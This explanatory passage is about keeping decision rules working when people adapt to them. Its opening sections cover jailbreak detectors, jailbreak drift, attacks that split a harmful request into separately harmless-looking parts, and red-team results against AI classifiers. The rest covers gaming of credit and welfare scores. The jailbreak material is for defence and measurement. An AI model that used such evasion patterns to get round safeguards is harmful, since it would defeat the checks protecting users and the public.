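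Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% can be a burden, because jailbreaks are much rarer in real use than in the dataset, where they make up about one prompt in six. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a million prompts would contain 100 of them. The detector would catch nearly all 100 and also flag about 1,000 harmless prompts, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

The data are from 2023, early in the history of chatbots. More than three-quarters of the jailbreaks were drawn from the same 76 prompts, so much of the measured drift reflects changes in votes on one website. This repetition probably also helped the detector keep up, since a prompt it had learned one week often came back the next with a different question attached.

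Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to beat it. The detector never blocked anyone, so none of the change in the data can be a response to it, and all of it counts as outside drift. Some of the change may have been a response to the chatbots, because companies trained them to resist known jailbreaks and users had to find others, but votes can't separate that from changing fashions or new chatbot releases. The study shows that jailbreaks drift, but not how people would have responded to the detector, and its 0.3% miss rate was measured when nobody was trying to evade detection.

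A further test shows how much the result depends on gradual change. The researchers generated prompts with two automated attack methods that the detector had never seen. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, the detector caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other. A second system, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79% by checking what a prompt does instead of how it looks. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten other harmful questions and checks whether the rest of the prompt still draws harmful answers. On the main dataset, active monitoring was less accurate than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, but its accuracy did not decline over the ten months.

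### What attackers do when safeguards improve

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has described one full round of attack and defence. In 2025 it introduced classifiers that checked requests to the model and its answers separately. In its tests, these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that further testing then turned up attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. The company replaced the separate checks with one that reads both together, which cut successful attempts by more than half. In 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness in the improved system and no universal jailbreak.

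Here too, disguising a request could make the answer much worse. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, some of the jailbreaks cut the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. Others did less damage, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find jailbreaks that do even less. These attackers were testers whose job was to find weaknesses, so the results show what a determined person can do, not what most people try after a refusal.

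Other testers have measured how much harder universal jailbreaks have become to find. In December 2025, the UK government reported that the time its AI Security Institute needed to find one had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported times of 10 minutes and 7 hours for models released about six months apart, and said that the Institute had still broken every system it tested. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, found none in the latest Claude and GPT models or in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but did find them in models from other developers. A failed search sets a minimum on the effort needed to find a jailbreak, though a different method might still succeed.

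These tests let the attacker adapt to each model, whereas tests that reuse old attacks measure only how well a model resists those attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. Companies can train against methods that are already public, so attackers may have moved on to new methods even if the old ones succeed less often.

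Reports on real misuse come from the companies' own investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups it had banned for activities such as writing malicious software and running scams. Its models refused openly malicious requests, and much of what the groups asked for instead fell into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone" of requests that an ordinary programmer or translator could also make. One influence operation returned after an earlier ban. Some groups used several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports. A stricter safeguard at one company may therefore move misuse elsewhere, and that company's data would then show a fall in misuse even though overall misuse had not fallen.

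One scam network removed a punctuation mark from its text after people online had linked the mark to AI writing. The scammers were adapting to a rule they had only heard about, like the job candidates who described themselves as analytical because they thought an AI would prefer it.

These case studies don't show what the groups would have asked for without the refusals. Some may have wanted only the ordinary-looking help from the start. The reports also cover only the misuse that the companies caught. For example, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had identified these accounts, so the analysis leaves out attackers who adapted well enough to escape notice.

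Differences between one year's reports and the next may also reflect changes in detection. If a company improves its detection of one kind of misuse, it will catch more of that kind even if attackers behave as before. Anthropic used its analysis of the 832 accounts to update its classifiers. Anthropic (2026) then reported in September how misuse had changed since its 2025 reports, and said it had again used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Separating changes in attackers' behavior from changes in detection would require counting attempts before and after a dated update with the same detection method.

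Updates also change how harmless users behave. Anthropic notes that security staff and attackers may both ask a model to look for weaknesses in software, and it trains its classifiers to sort such requests into four categories by how likely they are to be dangerous. Its biology safeguards had caught many ordinary questions, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut switches to a weaker model by about 85%. People with everyday health questions then had less reason to rephrase them. A monitor who counted every rephrased question as attempted evasion would have seen attacks appear to fall.

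At Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, security staff make this distinction by hand. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's guardrail, a small model that screens the inputs and outputs of its customers' chatbots. The system measures how far each new conversation is from the ten most similar examples in the guardrail's training data. It keeps conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours, and groups them by similarity. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise.

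Measuring a conversation's distance from the training data detects new subjects better than new jailbreak techniques. It shows only that a conversation is unusual, so a person still has to judge why. The company's staff collect new jailbreak techniques themselves, from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of them unreliable. After staff confirm a threat, the system generates training examples and updates the guardrail in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the whole job. In two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

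## Can secrecy or regular retraining stop gaming?

A lender can try to limit gaming by keeping its rule secret, so that applicants don't know what to aim for, or by retraining on recent data whenever the rule's decisions get worse. Many organisations do both.

### Keeping the rule secret

In the loan example, a cut-off of 0.6 makes no errors if applicants know nothing about it, because nobody has a reason to move. A published cut-off of 0.8 makes no errors either, but reliable applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 have to work to reach it, and secrecy would spare them that effort. The Kenyan experiment also gives secrecy some support, since the standard rule was more accurate when hidden.

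But Hardt and colleagues warned that outsiders can often work out a secret rule from its decisions. In Germany, a campaign collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret credit score of SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. Applicants then respond to a possibly wrong estimate of the rule.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that trains a strategy-robust rule, keeps it secret, and hopes that applicants' estimates will be close enough for the rule to work as planned. They define

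price of opacity = error when applicants respond to their estimate − error when they respond to the real rule.

A small mistake in the estimate can make this price large. In the loan example, when applicants thought the cut-off was 0.70 instead of 0.80, the lender refused every reliable applicant with a natural score between 0.60 and 0.80, or 20% of all applicants. The lender would refuse the same 20% if everyone believed the cut-off was 0.79. Only 1% of natural scores lie between 0.79 and 0.80, but many applicants with lower scores would raise them to 0.79 and still be refused. If everyone believed the cut-off was 0.81, the lender would wrongly refuse only the 1% between 0.60 and 0.61, who would think raising their scores that far was not worth the effort.

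Secrecy can also improve a bad rule. If the real cut-off is 0.60 and everyone believes it is 0.59, the applicants who would have gamed their way in stop at 0.59 and are refused. Errors fall from 20% to zero. Ghalme and colleagues prove that anyone whose result changes because of secrecy goes from approval to refusal. This helps the lender if those people are mostly unreliable and hurts it if they are mostly reliable. The price of opacity, meaning the error added by hiding the rule, is certain to be positive when the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the published rule's error. So a lender with a good strategy-robust rule has the most to lose by hiding it.

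Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Each simulated applicant saw some past decisions, estimated the rule from them and changed up to six features. When applicants saw only a few decisions, secrecy raised the robust rule's error by about 9 percentage points, and the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published rule. When each applicant saw 4,096 decisions, secrecy still raised the error by about 4 points.

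The researchers also simulated applicants who saw only the lender's decisions about nearby users in Prosper's social network. One applicant would have qualified with her true features, but the lender had refused nearly all her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. Secrecy can therefore hurt people with few successful contacts, who may already find it harder to borrow. The simulation used Prosper's own risk scores, not repayment records, to decide who was creditworthy, and a formula determined how applicants responded.

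### Telling applicants part of the rule

A lender can disclose some information about its rule without revealing all of it. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), applicants share a belief about which rules are likely, and the lender releases information that narrows the possibilities. Podimata explains that the aim is to tell qualified people enough to pass without telling unqualified people enough to game the rule.

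Suppose the real cut-off is 0.7, but applicants think 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely. To them, reaching 0.7 brings a 50% chance of approval, which is worth 0.5, so nobody raises a score by more than 0.1 to get there. The lender therefore approves exactly those who start at 0.6 or above, and makes no errors. Some applicants who start between 0.8 and 0.9 raise their scores to 0.9 unnecessarily, but total effort is still half of what a published cut-off of 0.8 would require. Once applicants learn that the cut-off is always 0.7, however, those who start between 0.5 and 0.6 also raise their scores to reach it.

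The lender could preserve the uncertainty by publishing a rule that is itself random. Podimata reports that the most accurate rule may have to be random, but that such rules can raise legal problems.

Other work favours partial disclosure. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that full opacity is not always best for the decision-maker, and proposes that regulators limit how much ambiguity a system may create. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) finds that differences between groups can be smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

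Existing laws rule out complete secrecy in much of lending. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this requires an intelligible explanation of how the person's data led to the result, and that a complex formula on its own is not enough. Neither law generally requires a lender to publish its exact weights and cut-off. A lender in 2026 can therefore keep some details private, but it has to plan for applicants who know which features counted against them.

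### Hiding a rule that keeps changing

Secrecy causes a further problem when the lender updates its rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who arrive one at a time and know the past rules but not the current one. Universities create this situation when they publish last year's admission cut-offs.

Suppose the lender replaces a cut-off of 0.6 with the best available cut-off, 0.8, but does not announce it. Reliable applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 still believe they qualify, so they do nothing, and the lender refuses them. The new rule has a 20% error rate until applicants find out about it.

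In the paper, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that came after it. When applicants have long memories, this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 10 if γ is 0.9. One of the paper's algorithms limits this increase by changing the rule only after several mistakes (12 for γ = 0.9), which gives applicants time to catch up.

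Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the lender to learn. Under a published rule, applicants who cannot reach approval leave their features unchanged, so the lender sees their natural features. Under a hidden rule, they may change their features anyway in the hope of approval. The lender then has to consider every set of natural features that could have led to the ones it sees, which can multiply its number of mistakes by the number of possibilities.

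These are worst-case results for algorithms that make no random choices, in a setting where some rule would judge everyone correctly. They also do not apply to applicants who know nothing about past rules.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the standard theory of what happens when a lender keeps retraining. Let θ stand for the settings of a rule, such as its cut-off, and D(θ) for the data that appear once that rule is in use. In repeated retraining, the lender chooses

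next θ = the rule with the lowest error on D(current θ).

A rule is stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same rule. A rule is optimal if it has the lowest error once people have responded to it. The lender can check whether a rule is stable using the data it already has, but to find an optimal rule it has to compare each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

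Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule under three conditions. The measure of error must be smooth, meaning that its slope never changes abruptly. It must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl with one lowest point. And the data must not react too strongly to changes in the rule. If β is the fastest the slope can change, γ the least curvature of the bowl, and ε the furthest the data can move per unit of change in the rule, then each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most

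εβ/γ.

If this number is 0.5, five rounds remove at least 96% of the distance. If it is 1 or more, or if either of the other conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

Even when retraining settles on a stable rule, that rule may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose odds depend on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a group of borrowers who would default 70% of the time if the bank predicted 50%. Suppose each extra percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add a quarter of a point to their default rate. If the bank predicts 70%, then 75% of them default. If it retrains and predicts 75%, then 76.25% default. The predictions soon settle at about 76.7%, where they match the actual default rate.

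Predicting a 90% default risk gives the lowest average squared error, even though only 80% of borrowers then default. Overstating the risk pushes more people into default, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. This lowers the error from 0.179 to 0.170 but harms borrowers, so "optimal" here means only that the bank's predictions are as accurate as possible.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on credit records from 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly, but swung back and forth when they responded strongly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about strong responses. If clicks on a platform depend 90% on where an item appears and 10% on its quality, suitably constrained retraining will eventually rank items by quality. However,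 only the ranking is reliable, and a lender with a fixed cut-off also needs the size of the scores to be reliable.

### Why retraining stops at 0.7

The loan example does not meet Perdomo and colleagues' conditions, because the lender measures error by counting wrong decisions, and a tiny change in the cut-off can alter the decision for a fifth of applicants.

Suppose the lender first publishes a cut-off of 0.60. Unreliable applicants between 0.40 and 0.60 raise their scores to exactly 0.60 and then default. In the lender's records, everyone at 0.60 has defaulted and everyone above has repaid. Raising the cut-off to 0.61 seems to solve the problem, though the lender would then refuse the 1% of applicants between 0.60 and 0.61, who are reliable.

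Once the lender publishes the 0.61 cut-off, however, applicants between 0.41 and 0.61 move up to it, and the lender gets 19% errors instead of the 1% it expected. It retrains and raises the cut-off again. Each time, the group at the cut-off loses some unreliable applicants, who can no longer reach it, and gains the same number of reliable ones, who now have to move up to qualify.

At any cut-off c between 0.6 and 0.8, the bunched group contains unreliable applicants with true scores from c − 0.2 to 0.6, and reliable ones from 0.6 to c. Their shares of all applicants are

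unreliable: 0.8 − c

reliable: c − 0.6.

These are equal when c = 0.7. The table follows the lender in steps of 0.01, leaving out some of the middle ones.

| Published cut-off | Unreliable applicants bunched there | Reliable applicants bunched there | Errors at this cut-off | Errors the lender expects if it adds 0.01 | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 1% | Raises it |
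| 0.61 | 19% | 1% | 19% | 2% | Raises it |
| 0.65 | 15% | 5% | 15% | 6% | Raises it |
| 0.69 | 11% | 9% | 11% | 10% | Raises it |
| 0.70 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% | Stops |

With a cut-off of 0.70, the lender wrongly approves 10% of applicants, while a cut-off of 0.80 would make no errors. But if the lender judged 0.80 by the scores people show under the current rule, it would expect 20% errors, because it would refuse the reliable 10% who are bunched at 0.70 and another reliable 10% who score between 0.70 and 0.80. It has no record of how applicants would respond to the new cut-off, when all of these reliable applicants would raise their scores to 0.80 and none of the unreliable ones would.

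If the lender had started with a cut-off of 0.80, it would have had no reason to change it, because everyone bunched there repays. Every cut-off from 0.70 to 0.80 is stable in this sense, and retraining that starts below 0.70 stops at the first one it reaches.

No cut-off is stable when only some people respond to it, as the earlier example with one applicant in ten who never adjusts showed. Retraining in small steps raises the cut-off to 0.69, drops it back to 0.60 to include the reliable people who did not adjust, and starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that retraining cycles in this way under the standard model.

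The gap in scores just below each cut-off gives the lender a better clue than the one retraining uses. For every cut-off in the table, no observed score falls in the 0.2 just below it, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. Adding 0.2 to the original cut-off of 0.6 gives 0.8 in one step. Real data may not show such a clear gap, as the smooth FICO scores suggest.

More generally, the lender can try several rules, model how people respond to each, and choose the rule that the model predicts will do best. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, credit this approach to Lin and Zrnic, who argue that its benefits outweigh the errors from an imperfect model of the responses. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, identify conditions under which a step-by-step search can find the optimal rule. Real tests are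 rare because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a bank sees only the responses to the rule it has deployed, and applicants may take years to change their finances and reapply.

### When lenders and borrowers adapt to each other

Retraining more often does not always help a lender. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and borrowers who gradually switch to whichever strategy has had the highest payoff. Lenders choose a moderate or a strict cut-off. Reliable borrowers can pay to improve their applications or do nothing, and unreliable borrowers can fake their applications or pay more to become reliable.

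Moderate lenders approve all of these borrowers, including the fakers. Strict lenders approve only reliable borrowers who have improved their applications. In one version, half of the borrowers start out reliable. For all 8,000 starting mixes of behaviour that the researchers tried, every lender became strict, reliable borrowers had to improve their applications to get loans they already deserved, and unreliable borrowers kept faking without success.

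In another version, 85% of borrowers are reliable, a repaid loan earns the lender 20, and a default costs it 50. A second outcome is then possible, in which lenders stay moderate, reliable borrowers do nothing extra, and fakers get loans. Lenders still make an average profit of 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 per applicant, but would make 17 if they were strict and reliable borrowers improved their applications.

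The share of starting mixes that led to fakers getting loans rose from 30% when lenders and borrowers adapted equally fast to 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast. A strict lender loses reliable borrowers who have not improved their applications. If all the unreliable borrowers fake, a moderate cut-off earns more as long as over 44% of reliable borrowers have not improved theirs. Fast lenders switch to the moderate cut-off while more than 44% have yet to improve. Once fewer than 10% of lenders are strict, improving an application is no longer worthwhile, so reliable borrowers stop doing it and lenders keep the moderate cut-off.

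Couto and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 study by Zrnic and colleagues, in which a faster decision-maker lowered the risk for both sides. They suggest the difference may arise because their own model has many lenders instead of one. Neither result shows how often a real bank should retrain, and Couto and colleagues chose their payoffs for illustration.

In the model, better detection helped more than speed. When moderate lenders could spot fakers, 96% of starting mixes led to moderate cut-offs, honest improvement by unreliable borrowers and no extra costs for reliable ones. When strict lenders could spot fakers and also told refused borrowers how to qualify, most mixes led unreliable borrowers to improve, but reliable ones still faced extra costs. From other mixes, the market cycled. Moderate cut-offs encouraged faking, which made lenders stricter, and the stricter cut-offs encouraged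 improvement until lenders eased them again.

### What retraining does to a monitor's reference

Monitors often replace their reference sample when the lender retrains, so that they compare new data with the data used to train the current model. If people gamed the old rule, the new reference sample includes their gamed data, and the monitor treats it as normal.

In the loan example, the average natural score is 0.50. When the lender publishes a cut-off of 0.60, a fifth of applicants raise their scores by an average of 0.1, so the average shown score rises to 0.52. It stays there as the lender raises the cut-off in steps to 0.70, because at each cut-off a fifth of applicants raise their scores by the same average amount. A monitor that tracks the average and updates its reference after each retraining would detect only the first shift.

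In the data from before the lender published its rule, everyone with a score of 0.60 or above repaid. With retraining, repayment among approved applicants rises from 67% at a cut-off of 0.60 to 80% at 0.70, so each retraining looks like a success when compared with the previous reference.

Once the rule is stable, the data stop changing, so a drift alarm that compares one month with the next stops going off even though 10% of applicants still get loans by gaming the rule. The jailbreak detector that retrained on its own labels did well, but nobody in that study was trying to evade it.

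A lender can also get stuck with a rule that is too strict. At a published cut-off of 0.90, it approves only people with true scores of 0.70 or above, all of whom repay. It wrongly refuses the 10% with true scores between 0.60 and 0.70, but never sees that they would have repaid. Fybish and Susnjak describe this as a feedback loop in which past decisions determine which outcomes are available for training. Retraining on approved loans alone would never give the lender a reason to lower the cut-off.

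The monitor can preserve the original comparison by permanently keeping a sample from before the rule took effect. In the example, hardly anyone in that sample would have scored exactly 0.70, whereas a fifth of applicants now do. But wages, prices and the mix of applicants also change for reasons unrelated to the rule, so after a few years a difference between that sample and current applicants could reflect gaming, improvement, these outside changes or all three.

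## What can inputs and outcomes show about the cause of a shift?

Some patterns in the inputs are hard to explain without the rule. The most distinctive is a cluster of cases just past the cut-off with a gap below it. After the lender publishes a cut-off of 0.6, a fifth of applicants score exactly 0.6 and nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A general pay rise would not produce this pattern, because it would lift scores along the whole scale.

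Timing is another clue. If the pile first appears in the month after the lender publishes its rule, a slow change in wages or in the mix of applicants is unlikely to have caused it. The timing is weaker evidence if something else happened that month, such as an advertising campaign that brought in new customers.

People who game a rule also tend to change whatever is easiest to change. In the Kenyan experiment, texts were much easier to change than calls. If a lender scores both and texts shift sharply while calls stay the same, applicants are probably responding to the score, because a new job or a move to another city would usually affect both.

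The lender can also check related features that the rule ignores. If card balances have fallen on the day the bank reports them but not on average over the month, applicants have probably not reduced their debts.

### Testing for a pile at the cut-off

Economists have a formal test for the pile, which they developed to check their own research. To estimate a benefit's effect, they often compare people who only just qualified for it with people who only just missed out. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which may be false if people can choose their side of the line. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed testing for this by comparing the number of people just on either side of the line.

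If nobody adjusts their score, the number of people at each score should change gradually across the cut-off. McCrary's test sorts the scores into narrow bins, none of which crosses the cut-off, and counts the people in each. It then fits a line to the counts on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bins nearest the cut-off. The two lines give two estimates of the density at the cut-off, meaning the share of people per unit of score: f₊ from above and f₋ from below. The size of the break is

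θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

which is zero if the two lines meet. Its standard error, the typical size of a break that arises by chance, is about

√[(4.8 / nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)],

where n is the number of people and h is the width of the range of scores that the test uses on each side.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, uses scores within 0.1 of the cut-off, and finds densities of 1.2 just above it and 0.8 just below. Then θ is about 0.41 with a standard error of 0.10, and a break this large would almost never arise by chance. With 1,000 applicants and the same densities, the standard error would be 0.32, and the break could easily arise by chance.

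McCrary applied the test to two kinds of American vote. In 16,917 elections to the House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, θ was −0.06 with a standard error of 0.11, so there was no sign that candidates could arrange to win narrowly. In 35,052 votes by House members between 1857 and 2004, θ was 0.52 with a standard error of 0.08. Proposals were 2.6 times as likely to pass by one or two votes as to fail by one or two. Members can see how their colleagues vote and can trade favours, and bills expected to pass narrowly are the most likely to come to a vote. A break therefore shows that people had some control over which side of the cutoff a result fell on, but not that they acted dishonestly.

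The test can also miss manipulation. McCrary imagines teachers who mark an exam that decides who must go to summer school. They lower the marks of some students who would benefit from going, and raise the marks of an equal number whom it would harm. The counts on each side stay the same, so the test does not detect the manipulation. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) derives the extra assumption the test needs to detect the manipulation that spoils economists' comparisons. Changes that cancel out like this are less of a problem for a lender, because nearly all applicants want the same decision.

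Applicants who cannot control their scores exactly are a bigger problem. Someone at 0.5 might aim for 0.65 and land anywhere between 0.55 and 0.75. If most applicants have only this much control, the distribution of scores stays smooth across the cut-off. McCrary notes that such partial control usually does little harm to economists' comparisons, because people just above and just below the line are still alike, but the lender still approves people who will default. The smooth FICO scores around 620 are therefore evidence against precise gaming, but not against all gaming. And when every extra point earns a little more money, as in the Kenyan experiment, there is no cut-off where scores could pile up.

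### Colombia's poverty score

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) estimates that manipulation of a Colombian programme reached 7% of the health and social security budget. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software that calculated the scores, but municipalities processed the answers.

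Some time after July 1997, the government sent municipal administrators a pamphlet containing the formula. Camacho and Conover examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years, they found no consistent break in the number of people at a score of 47. From 1998, the number dropped sharply just above 47, and this drop grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover then checked other explanations for the drop at 47. The formula's arithmetic alone could have produced more scores below 47 than above it, but the number of ways to reach each score changes smoothly around that line. To test whether a recession in 1999 had caused the drop by making more people poor, they applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody stood to gain from a low score. They found no break at 47 in any year. Municipalities might also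 have become better at finding poor neighbourhoods, but the split of interviews between richer and poorer areas stayed fairly constant, and better targeting would have moved the whole distribution down without a sudden drop at exactly 47.

Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where many families interviewed in the same month had almost identical answers, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in the 1993 survey. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records showed the same schooling, earnings, possessions and supervisor. This points to someone with access to many records, because a respondent copying a neighbour could not have produced it.

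The break was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before the next one. This fits the idea that local politicians lowered scores to win votes.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed. The pile cannot show how many of them were poor enough to deserve the insurance. The date doesn't settle the cause either, because the formula was released at about the same time as people were learning that they needed a low score to qualify. Many had at first believed that an interview was enough. Both changes made low scores more attractive to politicians.

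### A welfare score in Georgia

*Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies a cash benefit for poor families in the country of Georgia, where households adjusted their own scores. A government agency interviews each household and calculates a score from its income, spending, possessions and members, and lower scores bring more money. The benefit falls by 10 lari (about $3.50) a month per member when a household's score rises above 57,000 or 60,000, and by 30 lari per member when it rises above 65,000. A household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new interview after a year.

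The researchers had the records of every interview from April 2015 to June 2019, so they could compare each household's first score with its last. The first scores were distributed smoothly across all three cutoffs. The last scores were concentrated just below 65,000, with far fewer just above it, but their distribution remained smooth at 57,000 and 60,000, where less money was at stake.

The records also included the reason for each new interview. About 10% of households just below 65,000 and about 30% of those just above asked for one. Interviews that the agency ordered itself, for example after a birth, were equally common on both sides. A general change in living conditions could hardly explain the jump in requests at 65,000.

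McConnell and Millán-Quijano studied households that had started just above 65,000. To account for ordinary change, they compared those that had asked for an interview with those whose interview the agency had ordered. Households that had asked were more likely to have lost rural possessions, especially livestock, but their land and buildings did not change. This is expected, since livestock is easier to sell or hide than land. The records do not show whether these households hid their animals, which would leave them as well off as before, or sold them, which would leave them with the money instead.

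Some families also had a good reason to ask for a second interview, since a score from a single interview can be wrong. A family wrongly placed just above the line gains more from a correction than one just below it. If households mostly ask when they have missed out, scores will pile up below the line even if everyone tells the truth, much as scores rise when only students who failed retake a test. McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat every request as attempted manipulation, so some of what they count may be honest correction. The loss of livestock suggests that correction was not the whole explanation.

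Between 11% and 13% of households just above the line managed to move below it, according to three methods of estimation. The extra payments and interviews cost about a quarter of what the government had originally paid to households scoring between 65,000 and 70,000.

### What repayment adds

Genuine improvement can also produce a pile, because someone who saves or studies to reach a cut-off has little reason to go further. Suppose that raising a score in the loan example really does make people reliable. With a published cut-off of 0.6, the same applicants then move to the same place as they did under gaming, so the inputs look identical. The table compares this case with gaming at two cut-offs.

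| Published cut-off | What raising a score does | Applicants at exactly the cut-off | Repayment among them | Repayment among those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Nothing (gaming) | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | Makes people reliable (improvement) | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Nothing (gaming) | 20% | 100% | 100% |

At a cut-off of 0.6, the applicants bunched at the cut-off all default if they gamed the rule and all repay if they improved. The lender should compare them with borrowers just above the cut-off, because a recession would lower repayment in both groups, while gaming lowers it only among those at the cut-off.

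Real piles will usually be mixed. Suppose borrowers just above a cut-off normally repay 90% of the time, people from below it used to repay 60% of the time, and borrowers in the pile now repay 70% of the time. If the pile contains only people who repay at 90% and unchanged people from below, the unchanged people must make up two-thirds of it, since a third of 90 plus two-thirds of 60 is 70. But repayment would also be 70% if everyone in the pile came from below and had improved a little.

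At a cut-off of 0.8, the comparison can't distinguish gaming from improvement. Only applicants who would have repaid anyway can reach the cut-off, so those in the pile repay as well as everyone above it, even though they gamed the rule. The last two rows of the table show the same figures, so a monitor who took good repayment as proof of improvement would wrongly conclude that the rule had turned a fifth of applicants into reliable borrowers.

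A lender with a good strategy-robust rule is the most likely to fall into this trap, because such a rule is designed to admit only people who will repay. The lender's decisions are correct, but the hidden gaming still matters. Applicants in the pile spend, on average, half of what the loan is worth to them on reaching the cut-off. If gaming becomes cheaper, unreliable applicants will start to reach 0.8 too. A lender that believes its cut-off makes people reliable may also raise it further and refuse applicants who would have repaid.

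### When outcomes come late or not at all

Lenders must also wait for outcomes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a loan default becomes known only months after the decision, and that a fraud may become known only when a customer complains. At a published cut-off of 0.6, a third of the loans in the example go to people who have gamed the rule. If the lender makes 1,000 loans a month and learns the result of each after a year, it will have made about 4,000 loans to people who gamed the rule before the first results arrive.

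Until outcomes are known, a monitor can estimate performance from the inputs. A common method, importance weighting, takes past cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds of people who have become more common. In the savings example, where the share of apparent savers rose to 60%, the method predicts an overall repayment rate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. This is right if people really saved or had a pay rise, but too high after gaming or the one-off state payment, when the true rate is still 72%. The method assumes a covariate shift, but the monitor still needs to find out whether one has occurred.

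Leest and colleagues measured this kind of error with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers used the service less. In another, a fault in the data pipeline replaced the activity records of half the customers with zeros, although their behaviour had not changed. The researchers used two methods to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Importance weighting was off by 0.01 when customers had changed and by 0.16 when the pipeline had failed. A method that assumes the opposite, that the records changed and the outcomes did not, was off by 0.41 and 0.05. Each method worked only when its assumption was correct. Gaming resembles the pipeline failure, because the recorded figure changes and the outcome does not, so importance weighting is likely to mislead a monitor when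 people game a rule.

A lender also learns about repayment only from the people it approved. It can still measure repayment in the pile, because everyone at the cut-off gets a loan, but it may not know how they would have repaid before they raised their scores. Suppose the lender used a secret cut-off of 0.8 for years and then published it. A fifth of applicants now score exactly 0.8, and all of them repay. They may have become reliable by saving, or they may have been reliable all along and the cut-off was too strict. The lender could tell which from repayment records for people with natural scores between 0.6 and 0.8, but it has never lent to any of them. For the same reason, the lender with the mixed pile would not have the 60% figure for people from below the cut-off.

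Even prompt and complete outcomes cannot always show what caused a shift. In the savings example, they could not distinguish gaming from the state payment. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case in which sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the illness becomes more severe over time, the link between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment works as well as before. If nobody records severity, observation alone cannot rule out this explanation. A lender that sees repayment fall among applicants with savings has the same problem if it cannot see how secure their jobs are.

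### A second measurement with nothing at stake

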